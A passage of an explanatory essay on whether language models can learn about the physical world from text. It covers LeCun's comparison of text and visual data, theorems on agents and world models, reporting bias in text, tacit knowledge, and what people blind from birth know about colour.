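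Actions raise the same difficulty. Zhu notes that text contains many descriptions of what people did and what happened next. If a goal, the observations and the actions all appear in one sequence of tokens, next-token prediction trains a network to choose actions and predict their results. He adds that ordinary training on text does not ensure reliable predictions when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way, or over a long series of steps.

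Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, came at the question from the other end. They assumed that an agent is already good at reaching goals and proved what it must then know. Their world model is one in LeCun's strict sense, an approximation of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent must handle goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, including either-or goals, and its chance of success must always be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent can then recover an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

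|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible aims. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its first move shows which one that is, and a series of such choices can be used to estimate the probability of an outcome. For δ = 0.1 and an outcome that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.24 with goals of 11 steps and at most 0.07 with goals of 101 steps. In experiments, the error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even when they did not meet the theorem's assumptions about competence.

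The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at 101 steps is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the agent might know almost nothing about it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach with its next action without its choices revealing any useful world model.

The theorem supports LeCun's view that general agents need world models, but not his view of text, because it applies regardless of what the agent learned from. If a system trained only on text could reliably reach goals that take many steps in some environment, an outsider could reconstruct how that environment works from the system's choices, whether or not the system had an internal model that it used to plan. Published conversations and exam answers do not meet the theorem's condition, which requires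 success at a wide range of goals in an environment where actions have effects.

The environment in the proof is also simpler than a real kitchen. It has finitely many states, its laws stay fixed, the agent sees all of it, and the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is harder to meet in a kitchen, since no sequence of pushes can make a broken cup whole.

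## Comparing the amount of data in text and in vision

Even a perfect predictor can learn no more about the world than its training text contains. LeCun claims that all existing text contains too little for general intelligence. He supports this by comparing a language model's training data with what a small child has seen. He has made this comparison many times with different numbers, and the result depends heavily on which numbers he uses.

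### The calculation

In 2024 LeCun put the training text of a large model at 10¹³ tokens, which he described as roughly all the publicly available text on the internet. He counted two bytes per token:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to finish it. For the child, LeCun used 16,000 waking hours in the first four years, or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. He estimated in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. The slides for a Harvard talk by LeCun (2024) show how he got that rate, with two million nerve fibres carrying about 10 bytes a second each. The child's total is then

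5.76 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is 58 times as much data as the text contains, which LeCun rounds to 50. At that rate, a child takes in more data than the language model's training text contains after about 280 hours awake, which is less than a month.

In a later interview clip reported by IT之家, LeCun put the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each and the optic nerve's rate at 2 megabytes a second:

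(2 to 3) × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = (6 to 9) × 10¹³ bytes

5.76 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes (10¹⁴ bytes). Before rounding, the child's total is now 1.3 to 1.9 times the total for text, down from 58 times. Most of the drop comes from the tenfold cut in the visual rate, which alone would reduce the ratio to just under 6. The rest comes from the higher estimate for text. Part of that increase may only reflect how computers store tokens. Two bytes can represent 65,536 different tokens, so a larger vocabulary needs a third byte per token, even if the text is the same.

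*Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, quotes another version of LeCun's comparison, with 10¹⁴ bytes of text and an optic nerve that carries about one megabyte a second. Taken literally, these figures give the child 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, less than the text. If LeCun meant one megabyte a second for each eye, the totals are again about equal.

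The later figures still support a weaker argument about supply. LeCun says that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet, so developers cannot collect ten times as much. They can easily do so with video, because people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour, according to the Harvard slides. But LeCun's conclusion that text can never be enough is much stronger than this, and he kept it when the ratio fell at least thirtyfold. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Equal byte counts give no reason to believe this, because the claim is about how much each one learns.

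### How much the eye sends to the brain

The comparison depends on the rate at which the eye sends information to the brain, which biologists have measured. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from guinea pig ganglion cells, the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. They showed the retinas films that imitated natural motion, such as an object moving or the eye jumping to a new point, and repeated each film 60 to 100 times. Some of the variation in a cell's firing during a film repeats at every showing, and the rest is noise. Subtracting the entropy of the noise from the total entropy of the firing gives the information the cell sends about the film.

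Different types of ganglion cell averaged 6 to 13 bits a second, or about one byte. Koch and colleagues estimated 875,000 bits a second for the guinea pig's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells. A human retina has about ten times as many, and Live Science gives the human rate as roughly 10 million bits a second. That is 1.25 megabytes a second for one eye and 2.5 for two, so LeCun's later figure agrees well with the measurements.

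His earlier figure is closer to an upper limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of how fast people process information, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply a million fibres by 50 impulses a second, a rate that only particularly strong stimuli produce, and by two bits per impulse. They get at most 100 million bits a second for one eye, or 25 megabytes a second for both. The guinea pig cells fired well under 50 times a second during the natural films, so the lower rate is a better estimate of what a child receives while looking around a kitchen.

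Even the lower rate probably overstates the amount of distinct information, because Koch and colleagues added up the cells as if they were independent, although they note that the signals of different cells are partly correlated. The total depends much more on where in the visual system the rate is measured. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives 10¹⁰ bits a second reaching the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and 10⁴ arriving at the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. The table converts these rates into bytes over 16,000 hours, for comparison with the later estimate of 6 to 9 × 10¹³ bytes of text.

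| Where the information is counted | Source of the rate | Bytes over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | *The restless brain* | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Cone cells, both eyes | Zheng and Meister | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Optic nerves, upper limit | Zheng and Meister | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Optic nerves, natural scenes | Live Science | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Output of the retina, low estimate | *The restless brain* | 7 × 10¹² |
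| Input layer of the visual cortex | *The restless brain* | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

The estimates differ by a factor of a million, and whether vision supplies more data than text depends on the row of the table. The optic nerve is a reasonable place to count bytes because all visual information passes through it. It is less clear why those bytes should be compared with the bytes a computer uses to store token numbers.

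### Repetition and compression

Bytes measure how much data is stored or transmitted, and much of that data may be repetition. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so compression software stores a full frame now and then and mostly records changes in between. A child also sees the same kitchen every morning. The retina removes some of the repetition in what the eye sees, and Zheng and Meister estimate that it compresses the signal from the cones at least tenfold. But it can't remove the repetition from one morning to the next.

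Writers have already been much more selective. A sentence such as "the cup fell off the table and broke" leaves out the pattern on the cup and the light in the room. Fridman raised this objection in 2024, suggesting that language is already compressed and might contain enough to build a model of the world. LeCun partly agreed, saying, "Language might represent more information really, because it's already compressed." But he added that compression also makes language less redundant, so self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting one part of its data from another, works less well on it. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) summarizes a written version of LeCun's argument, in which this kind of learning needs redundancy.

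Information theory supports LeCun's reply up to a point. Suppose a network sees part *A* of its data and has to predict part *B*. The most that knowing *A* can reduce the average penalty is the mutual information of the two parts:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) − *H*(*A*, *B*)

Here *H*(*A*, *B*) is the entropy of the two parts together. If *A* and *B* are separate coin tosses, the mutual information is zero and the network can learn nothing about one from the other. This kind of training therefore needs data with some redundancy. A perfectly compressed file would be just as useless as the coin tosses, because its bits would look like them.

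But the amount of redundancy doesn't measure how much there is to learn. If *B* is always a copy of *A*, then *A* gives the network a full bit of information about *B* on each toss, yet after a million tosses the network has learned only to copy. Similarly, an hour of video of an empty room is highly redundant but contains little to learn. Text also has plenty of redundancy. Zheng and Meister cite Claude Shannon's estimate that English has an entropy of about one bit per character, whereas 26 letters and a space would need almost five if they were random and equally common.

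LeCun's own experience also counts against judging data by volume. He and his colleagues had worked on predicting video for about ten years, and he told Fridman that trying to learn good representations by reconstructing images or video had been "essentially a complete failure", although the same principle works very well for text. He blamed details that no system can predict, such as the texture of a carpet or the movement of leaves in the wind. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to discard such details and predict an abstract description of what remains. He said language has already lost much of this unpredictable detail. The raw figures for vision therefore include a great deal of data that his preferred method is designed to discard.

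### How much people take in and remember

Zheng and Meister estimated the rate of information in human behaviour. For tasks with a clear criterion for success, they divided the number of bits needed to specify the correct outcome by the time taken. A fast typist produces two words a second, at five characters a word and one bit a character, which makes 10 bits a second. A person solving a Rubik's cube blindfold first has to memorize one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements. The record holder memorized it in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Most of the other tasks they reviewed gave rates between 5 and 20 bits a second, though some estimates for reading and for recognizing objects reached 45 or 50.

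*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that this rate counts only what changes the outcome of the task, such as which key someone presses, not how hard they press it. At 10 bits a second, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's later figure. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone absorbing information at this rate day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

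These figures may badly underestimate the kind of knowledge LeCun has in mind. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in the New York Times (2024), objected that the review left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He thought including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister did consider one kind of unconscious learning. In a classic experiment, researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, so that the kittens saw edges within about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Learning this new range perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But the calculation covers only the range of angles in a scene, and a kitten has to learn much more than that to judge a jump.

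The psychologist Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember*, estimated how much information adults retain, and all his methods gave results of the order of 10⁹ bits, or about 125 megabytes. He used measured rates at which people store information in long-term memory and forget it, and he analysed how much information people need to perform memory tasks. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe one of his methods, which treats each remembered picture as a random string of bits. A new picture is less likely to match a stored one by accident if the strings are longer, so people's accuracy at recognizing pictures indicates how long the strings must be. Other researchers have disputed his methods, and he published a reply.

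Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned about the language. For each kind of knowledge, they subtracted the learner's remaining uncertainty from their initial uncertainty. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and treated a meaning as a region in a space of about 300 dimensions. Learning a word narrows its meaning by about one bit per dimension, which makes 12 million bits for the whole vocabulary. The sounds of words add 400,000 bits, their frequencies 80,000 and grammar only about 700. The total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a lower bound of 0.8 million bits and an upper bound of 41 million.

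Landauer's total is 80 times larger, but the two estimates cover different things. The 1.5 megabytes cover only knowledge of how English works, while Landauer tried to include everything a person remembers, including things learned through English, such as the plot of a novel or the date of a battle. Neither estimate separates what people learned by looking from what they learned by listening or reading, so the difference between them doesn't show how much human knowledge is nonverbal.

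### What the comparison can rule out

A data source can be too small to contain some body of knowledge. If *W* stands for the facts about the world that a system needs and *T* for the text, then

*I*(*W*; *T*) ≤ *H*(*T*)

The text cannot provide more information about those facts than it contains in total. At 0.75 words per token, five characters per word and one bit per character, 20 to 30 trillion tokens contain roughly 10 terabytes of information, or less if many documents repeat each other. That is about 80,000 times Landauer's estimate of human memory. Even at a thousand times Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a four-year-old would have absorbed only 72 gigabytes. Only their upper limit on what the brain's synapses could store, 50 terabytes, is larger than the total for text, and they call it a vast overestimate. LeCun's 2024 figure for four years of vision is more than 20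 times that limit, so no child could retain more than a small part of it.

These estimates make it very unlikely that text is too small to hold what a person knows about the physical world, but they don't show that text contains that knowledge. A century of thermometer readings from a weather station could fill a hard disk without containing anything about the station's colour. A network may also fail to learn facts that appear only rarely in its training text, because they have little effect on the training loss.

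The amount of visual data is an equally poor guide to what vision provides. A child could look at a poisonous mushroom for a year without learning what they could read in one sentence on a warning sign. But by watching honey land on toast for a few seconds, they can see how it coils and spreads in more detail than most written descriptions give. People blind from birth receive little or none of the visual data that LeCun counts and still develop human intelligence, although they learn about objects through touch, hearing and movement. A sighted child also chooses where to look and what to push, so they may learn things that they couldn't learn from a passive recording with the same number of bytes. We can't tell from the total amount of text or visual data whether a learner could find out from either what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed.

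## Knowledge that people do not or cannot write down

Knowledge may be missing from text because it is too obvious to mention, like the fact that a cup on a table moves with the table, or because nobody can put it into words, like a cyclist's ability to stay upright. A learner may be able to infer an obvious fact from what people write about other things, and anyone who notices that the fact is missing can write it down. If no words can convey a skill, more text won't help. Critics of language models often use examples of obvious, unwritten facts to support conclusions about knowledge that cannot be put into words.

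### Why text misrepresents how often things happen

Before modern language models, researchers built programs that collected general knowledge by counting statements in text. Many of these programs relied on the assumption that people write about things roughly as often as they happen. Gordon and Van Durme questioned this assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

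| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |

Per mile travelled in the United States, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes. Most races have more losers than winners.

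Let *f* be how often an event happens and *m* the chance that someone writes about any one occurrence of it. The ratio of two counts is then

*n*₁/*n*₂ = (*f*₁/*f*₂) × (*m*₁/*m*₂)

At 15 breaths a minute and 5 murders a year per 100,000 people, breaths outnumber murders by about 160 billion to one. If "murdered" appears four times as often as "breathed", a murder must be about 600 billion times as likely as a breath to be mentioned, though some of the mentions are of fictional murders. A program can't recover *f* from the counts alone, because it also needs *m*.

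Gordon and Van Durme attributed the distortion to two habits of writers. Writers leave out what the reader already knows, as Grice's account of conversation predicts, so they mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one. They also choose subjects that interest people, so they mention the homes lost in a forest fire more readily than the chipmunks. Gordon and Van Durme thought that some basic knowledge hardly ever gets into text, such as the facts that solid objects tend to keep their shape, that nobody can grab something out of reach, and that people can't walk through walls. LeCun's pushed table is a similar example. Some of this knowledge may be innate, and children learn some of it by handling things before they can speak.

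### Whether language models inherit the distortion

A language model does more than count phrases, so it might correct for some of this. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated the 2013 tests on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ..." and compared the scores for different actions with published statistics on how often people do them. The models gave some score to every action, even those missing from the phrase counts, and did better than the counts on blinking and eating. But they overestimated how often rare events such as dying happen. Overall, the models' estimates were further from the published statistics than the raw counts were, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for the other two, against 2.94 for the counts.

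The models' stories showed the same tendency toward drama. After "The man turned on the faucet", a small GPT model described water running in a steady stream. The largest GPT-2 model sometimes described water gushing out of the sink and sometimes the man's blood spraying everywhere.

Colour is easier to test, because researchers can ask people for the right answer. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. Paik and colleagues then tested 14 text-only models, none much larger than a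 billion parameters. For single-colour objects, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 63 with the text counts and only 40 with people's ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that training on text alone naturally limits understanding of language.

Results from much larger text models soon contradicted that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested such models on the same objects. For single-colour objects, choosing the colour that appears most often next to the object's name in text gives the right answer 43.9% of the time. After five worked examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 scored 19.7%, the largest 82.3%, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, 80.8%. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors and considered only one a clear mistake, a claim that picnic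 baskets are red. Across all 521 objects, larger versions of PaLM made predictions that were closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the text counts.

Without the worked examples, scores fell to 53.0% for PaLM and 71.2% for the largest GPT-3. Five examples can't teach the colours of 198 objects, so the models must already have learned many of them and needed the examples to give answers in the right form. Liu and colleagues point out that their counts cover only colours right next to the object's name. A longer passage might say that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, so the models may not have had to infer the fact from hints. Either way, the models learned the colours from text, which Paik and colleagues had doubted was possible. Researchers use probes to investigate the separate question of what models represent about colour internally.

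Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds effects of reporting bias, but mostly in harder tasks. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggested that models recognise impossible events more reliably than unlikely ones because of what writers report. Writers overreport unlikely events, so a model may overestimate their probability, whereas impossible events hardly appear in text at all. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models do not reliably tell even possible events from impossible ones when the possible event is unusual and related words do not hint at the answer. For example, a person could stir tea with a screwdriver but not with a puddle, and neither word is closely related to tea. The tests were small, with 154 pairs of events per English task and 57 per Mandarin task.

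Some apparent bias in a language model is correct prediction of what people write. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes the probability that an event happens from the probability that someone reports it. A model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" should match the coin if people always report how it lands, but a perfect predictor of their texts would favour "heads" if they mostly wrote about surprising runs of heads. Similarly, a perfect predictor of books would give "green" a higher probability than "yellow" before "banana", yet still answer "yellow" when asked what colour most bananas are, because people answer that question truthfully. Tests that read beliefs about the world directly from word probabilities, as Shwartz and Choi's did, can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge.

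Adding pictures does not remove the problem if people write the captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of two billion web images describe where objects are in relation to each other. Models trained on web captions were poor at spatial relations, and larger models trained on more data did no better. Commercial models from 2024 did far better on the spatial test, with several scoring over 97%, but the best score on a test of negation was 64.7%. Their developers have not disclosed the training data, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from scale or from specially collected data.

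Kamath and colleagues then paid people to describe 100 photographs. Under the instructions for an existing caption collection, two of the 100 captions mentioned something absent from the scene, and two described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for such information, 52 captions mentioned something absent and 44 described what came before or after. As Kamath and colleagues point out, asking would not have helped if these things were hard to put into words. This is good evidence that the information was missing only because nobody had a reason to write it.

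Models can also know an obvious fact and fail to use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on everyday problems with an unstated requirement and distracting numbers. For example, a model might recommend walking to a nearby car wash because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too. Models made this kind of mistake more often when a problem contained more numbers. When the researchers removed the original framing from a group of failed cases, the models could often supply the relevant knowledge. A wrong answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training text. None of these studies repeats the colour comparison on a text-only model from 2025 or 2026, so they do not establish how much of the older distortion remains.

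### How a learner can work out what nobody states

Gordon and Van Durme did not conclude that unstated knowledge is out of reach. They listed kinds of sentences that reveal it:

- "Both my legs hurt" takes for granted that a person normally has two legs.
- "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies, through the word "but", that dropped glasses often do.
- "The tree had no branches" would be a strange remark if trees usually had none.

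Text can also reveal physical relations that people rarely state. Few people write that a suitcase is bigger than a shirt, but many write about packing shirts into suitcases. A learner that knows things fit inside bigger things can use such descriptions to compare the sizes of many other pairs of objects.

Probability theory describes how weak clues add up. Let *R* be the rule that objects on a table usually move with it, and let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be passages that never state it, such as one about someone who slides a table slowly so that the soup won't spill. If the passages are independent, then

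odds of *R* after reading = odds of *R* before reading × [*P*(*e*₁ | *R*) / *P*(*e*₁ | not *R*)] × [*P*(*e*₂ | *R*) / *P*(*e*₂ | not *R*)] × ...

Suppose each passage is only 1.5 times as likely to appear if *R* is true as if it is false. Twenty independent passages would then multiply the odds of *R* by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Real passages are not fully independent, because writers copy each other, but there are far more than twenty. Training a language model to predict all these passages can have a similar effect, even though nobody programs it to do this calculation.

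Early models made poor use of these clues. Shwartz and Choi had several models choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event by scoring sentences that joined the two, and then added sentences of the "but it didn't break" kind. Accuracy usually fell, and the best model dropped from 61% to 60%. Always picking the more common answer position gave 55%. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet his eyes did not water. It had learned that onions go with watering eyes but did not handle "not" properly.

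### Knowing how and knowing that

Another old argument holds that some knowledge does not consist of facts at all, stated or unstated. In his 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting rules and then applying them. A person can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If doing it well required consulting another rule, the person would need yet another rule for that one, and so on, and would never act. Ryle gave the example of a poor chess player, who could memorise all the advice a strong player can think of and still play badly because he would not know when and how to use it.

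Some philosophers reject the division between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride, although you must grasp this fact practically. Their view does not make cycling easier to learn from a book, because a reader could believe the same fact without grasping it practically.

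Ryle's argument is less of a problem for language models than it may seem, because training is closer to practice than to memorising advice and does not give a model a list of rules to consult. Text also contains examples of some skills, such as published proofs and programs, so a model can learn proving and programming even if no expert can explain them, whereas text about cycling only describes it. Whether text contains examples of a skill is probably a better guide to what it can teach than whether experts can state their rules, and this supports LeCun's view of physical skills.

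### Polanyi's cyclist

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the most famous example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, which sends the bicycle along a curve and brings it upright. The tighter the curve, the stronger the effect. In the simplest model of a steady turn, a bicycle leaning at angle θ and moving at speed *v* balances when the radius *r* of its path satisfies

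tan θ = *v*² / (*gr*), so 1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

To stay upright, a cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve whose radius, for a given lean, is proportional to the square of the speed. With a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres a second and about 7 metres at half that speed. Polanyi noted that cyclists do not know this rule and that learning it would not enable anyone to ride. A rider would also have to account for other factors, and could not do so in time.

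He later summed up the general point by saying that we can know more than we can tell. *The Tiny, Grammar-Bound Island* (Jansen and Pooley, 2023) cites the phrase against language models, along with the work of the philosopher Susanne Langer. Langer held that pictures and music convey meanings that sentences cannot, and that sight and touch give people an understanding of space that they could never get from geometry described in words. Jansen and Pooley conclude that even a model of everything anyone has ever said would miss much of human intelligence.

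The examples are too weak to support their conclusion. Polanyi did tell his readers the rule for balancing a bicycle. They can't use it while cycling, but a motor with a tilt sensor could do the arithmetic many times a second. Similarly, a digital photograph of a million pixels could be printed as three million numbers, one for each pixel's amount of red, green and blue. No person could read them and see the scene, but a suitable neural network could recover it. Symbols can therefore sometimes record what people can't express in useful sentences. However, existing text contains few photographs in this form, and even fewer records of what a cyclist's muscles do.

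### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins thought the word "tacit" covered too many things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he classified tacit knowledge by why it stays unspoken.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because of how people deal with each other. They may keep secrets, not realise what a beginner needs to be told, or never have noticed that a detail of their own method matters. The obvious facts that caption writers leave out are also of this kind. More text could supply all of this knowledge, provided someone finds out what is missing.

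Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Collins imagined a rider in gravity so weak that the bicycle topples very slowly. That rider would have time to follow Polanyi's rule for balancing, whereas people on Earth react too slowly. More text could supply measurements, equations and even the program for a balancing machine, but a rider would still need some practice to train their reflexes and adjust the rule to their own body. Experiments with robots could test whether a system that learned about movement from text can guide a body it has never used.

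People acquire collective tacit knowledge by living in the society that holds it. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires knowing when a driver's glance means "go ahead", which varies between cities and over the years. Collins considered this the hardest kind for machines, because nobody can list the rules and they keep changing. But people write constantly about manners, misunderstandings and near misses, and their writing changes as customs do. More text, especially newer text, should therefore supply much of this knowledge. A model would still miss changes that came after its training ended, as well as customs that people follow but never discuss.

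### The TEA laser

Collins first became known for *The TEA Set* (1974), based on interviews with scientists at British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this new gas laser in 1970. Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success.

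The main criticism is that the study shows what the articles left out, not what articles cannot contain. Some of Collins's interviewees admitted that they answered rivals' questions truthfully without volunteering everything. The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that much of what researchers call tacit is merely unwritten, because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. Collins later gave an example that fits their argument. Certain electrical leads in the laser had to be short, and a builder could copy short leads from a working model without knowing that their length mattered. One sentence would be enough to state this requirement. Textbooks also explain that long leads slow an electrical discharge, so a reader who suspected the leads could have worked out the problem.

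Collins could accept this, since by his later classification most of the missing laser knowledge was relational. The study still gives a reason for caution about scientific text, because the people who wrote the articles did not always know which details mattered. Asking them to write longer articles would not have been enough.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether written advice from language models helps beginners acquire practical skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet without language models or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked on five biology tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without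 human instruction.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest advantage was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest harm, no effect and a large benefit.

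Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice.

The trial is only indirect evidence about what text contains, because the models advised people who had hands, eyes and time to practise, and both groups could watch videos. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey this kind of skill better than text. However, the models made many errors in a task that required exact analysis of written data, so a lack of manual skill cannot explain every failure. The cell culture result also counts against the idea that such skills have to pass from person to person. Hong and colleagues had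 expected that task to be hard because beginners traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it without one.

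## What blind people know about the visible world

People who have been blind from birth offer a natural experiment on how much language can teach. They have never seen a colour, and nothing they can touch or hear resembles one, so they must learn about colours from what other people say and write, and from what they infer from it. The philosopher John Locke expected them to learn very little this way. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites his argument that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat the word but believe it described how the petals feel.

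### Words for seeing and for colours

In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli, who began to use "look", "see" and colour words at about the same age as sighted children. If someone told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it. If they then told her to look, she explored it with her hands. By the age of four she understood that only physical things have colours and that people can detect them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. Although she could have learned something like looking through touch, she couldn't have learned about the existence of colours that way.

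Blind adults also know fine distinctions between visual words. They know that staring is intense and prolonged while peeking is brief, and that a flash comes and goes while a glow is steady. Bedny et al. (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar such words are in meaning. For words like "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle", the two groups' judgements correlated at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

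Saysani, Corballis and Corballis ran a similar test on colours in *Colour Envisioned* (2018). They asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar colours are from their names alone. Both groups' answers arranged the colours in much the same way, with red and orange close together, for example. In a later study, the same researchers asked people to rate colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe, and blind people's answers again resembled those of sighted people. Language models also learn some of this colour structure from text.

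People can know an object's colour without using that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarizes a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

### The appearance of animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny wanted to know how blind people learn what things look like. If blind people mainly remember descriptions, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. The researchers tested 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people online. Participants read the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

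To measure how easy each feature is to describe, the researchers asked sighted participants to label their piles. For each animal they then calculated

*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *n*ᵢ is the number of times people used a particular word and *N* is the total number of words. *D* is the chance that two words picked at random from the list are the same. If ten people say "grey" and ten say "brown", *D* is 180/380, or 0.47.

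| Feature | Average *D* for sighted people's labels | Correlation between the groups' sortings | Average correlation of one blind person with the sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though it was the easiest feature to describe. On every other feature, some blind participants gave answers that the researchers could not distinguish from sighted people's, but none did on colour.

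The blind participants' answers suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. Asked whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30% said that elephants have fur and 50% said that hippos do. Most mammals have fur, so this is a sensible guess for someone who knows only that a hippo is a mammal. Over half said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, while 75% of sighted participants said skin. The blind participants who said scales were right, but shark scales are too fine to see easily. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

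Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

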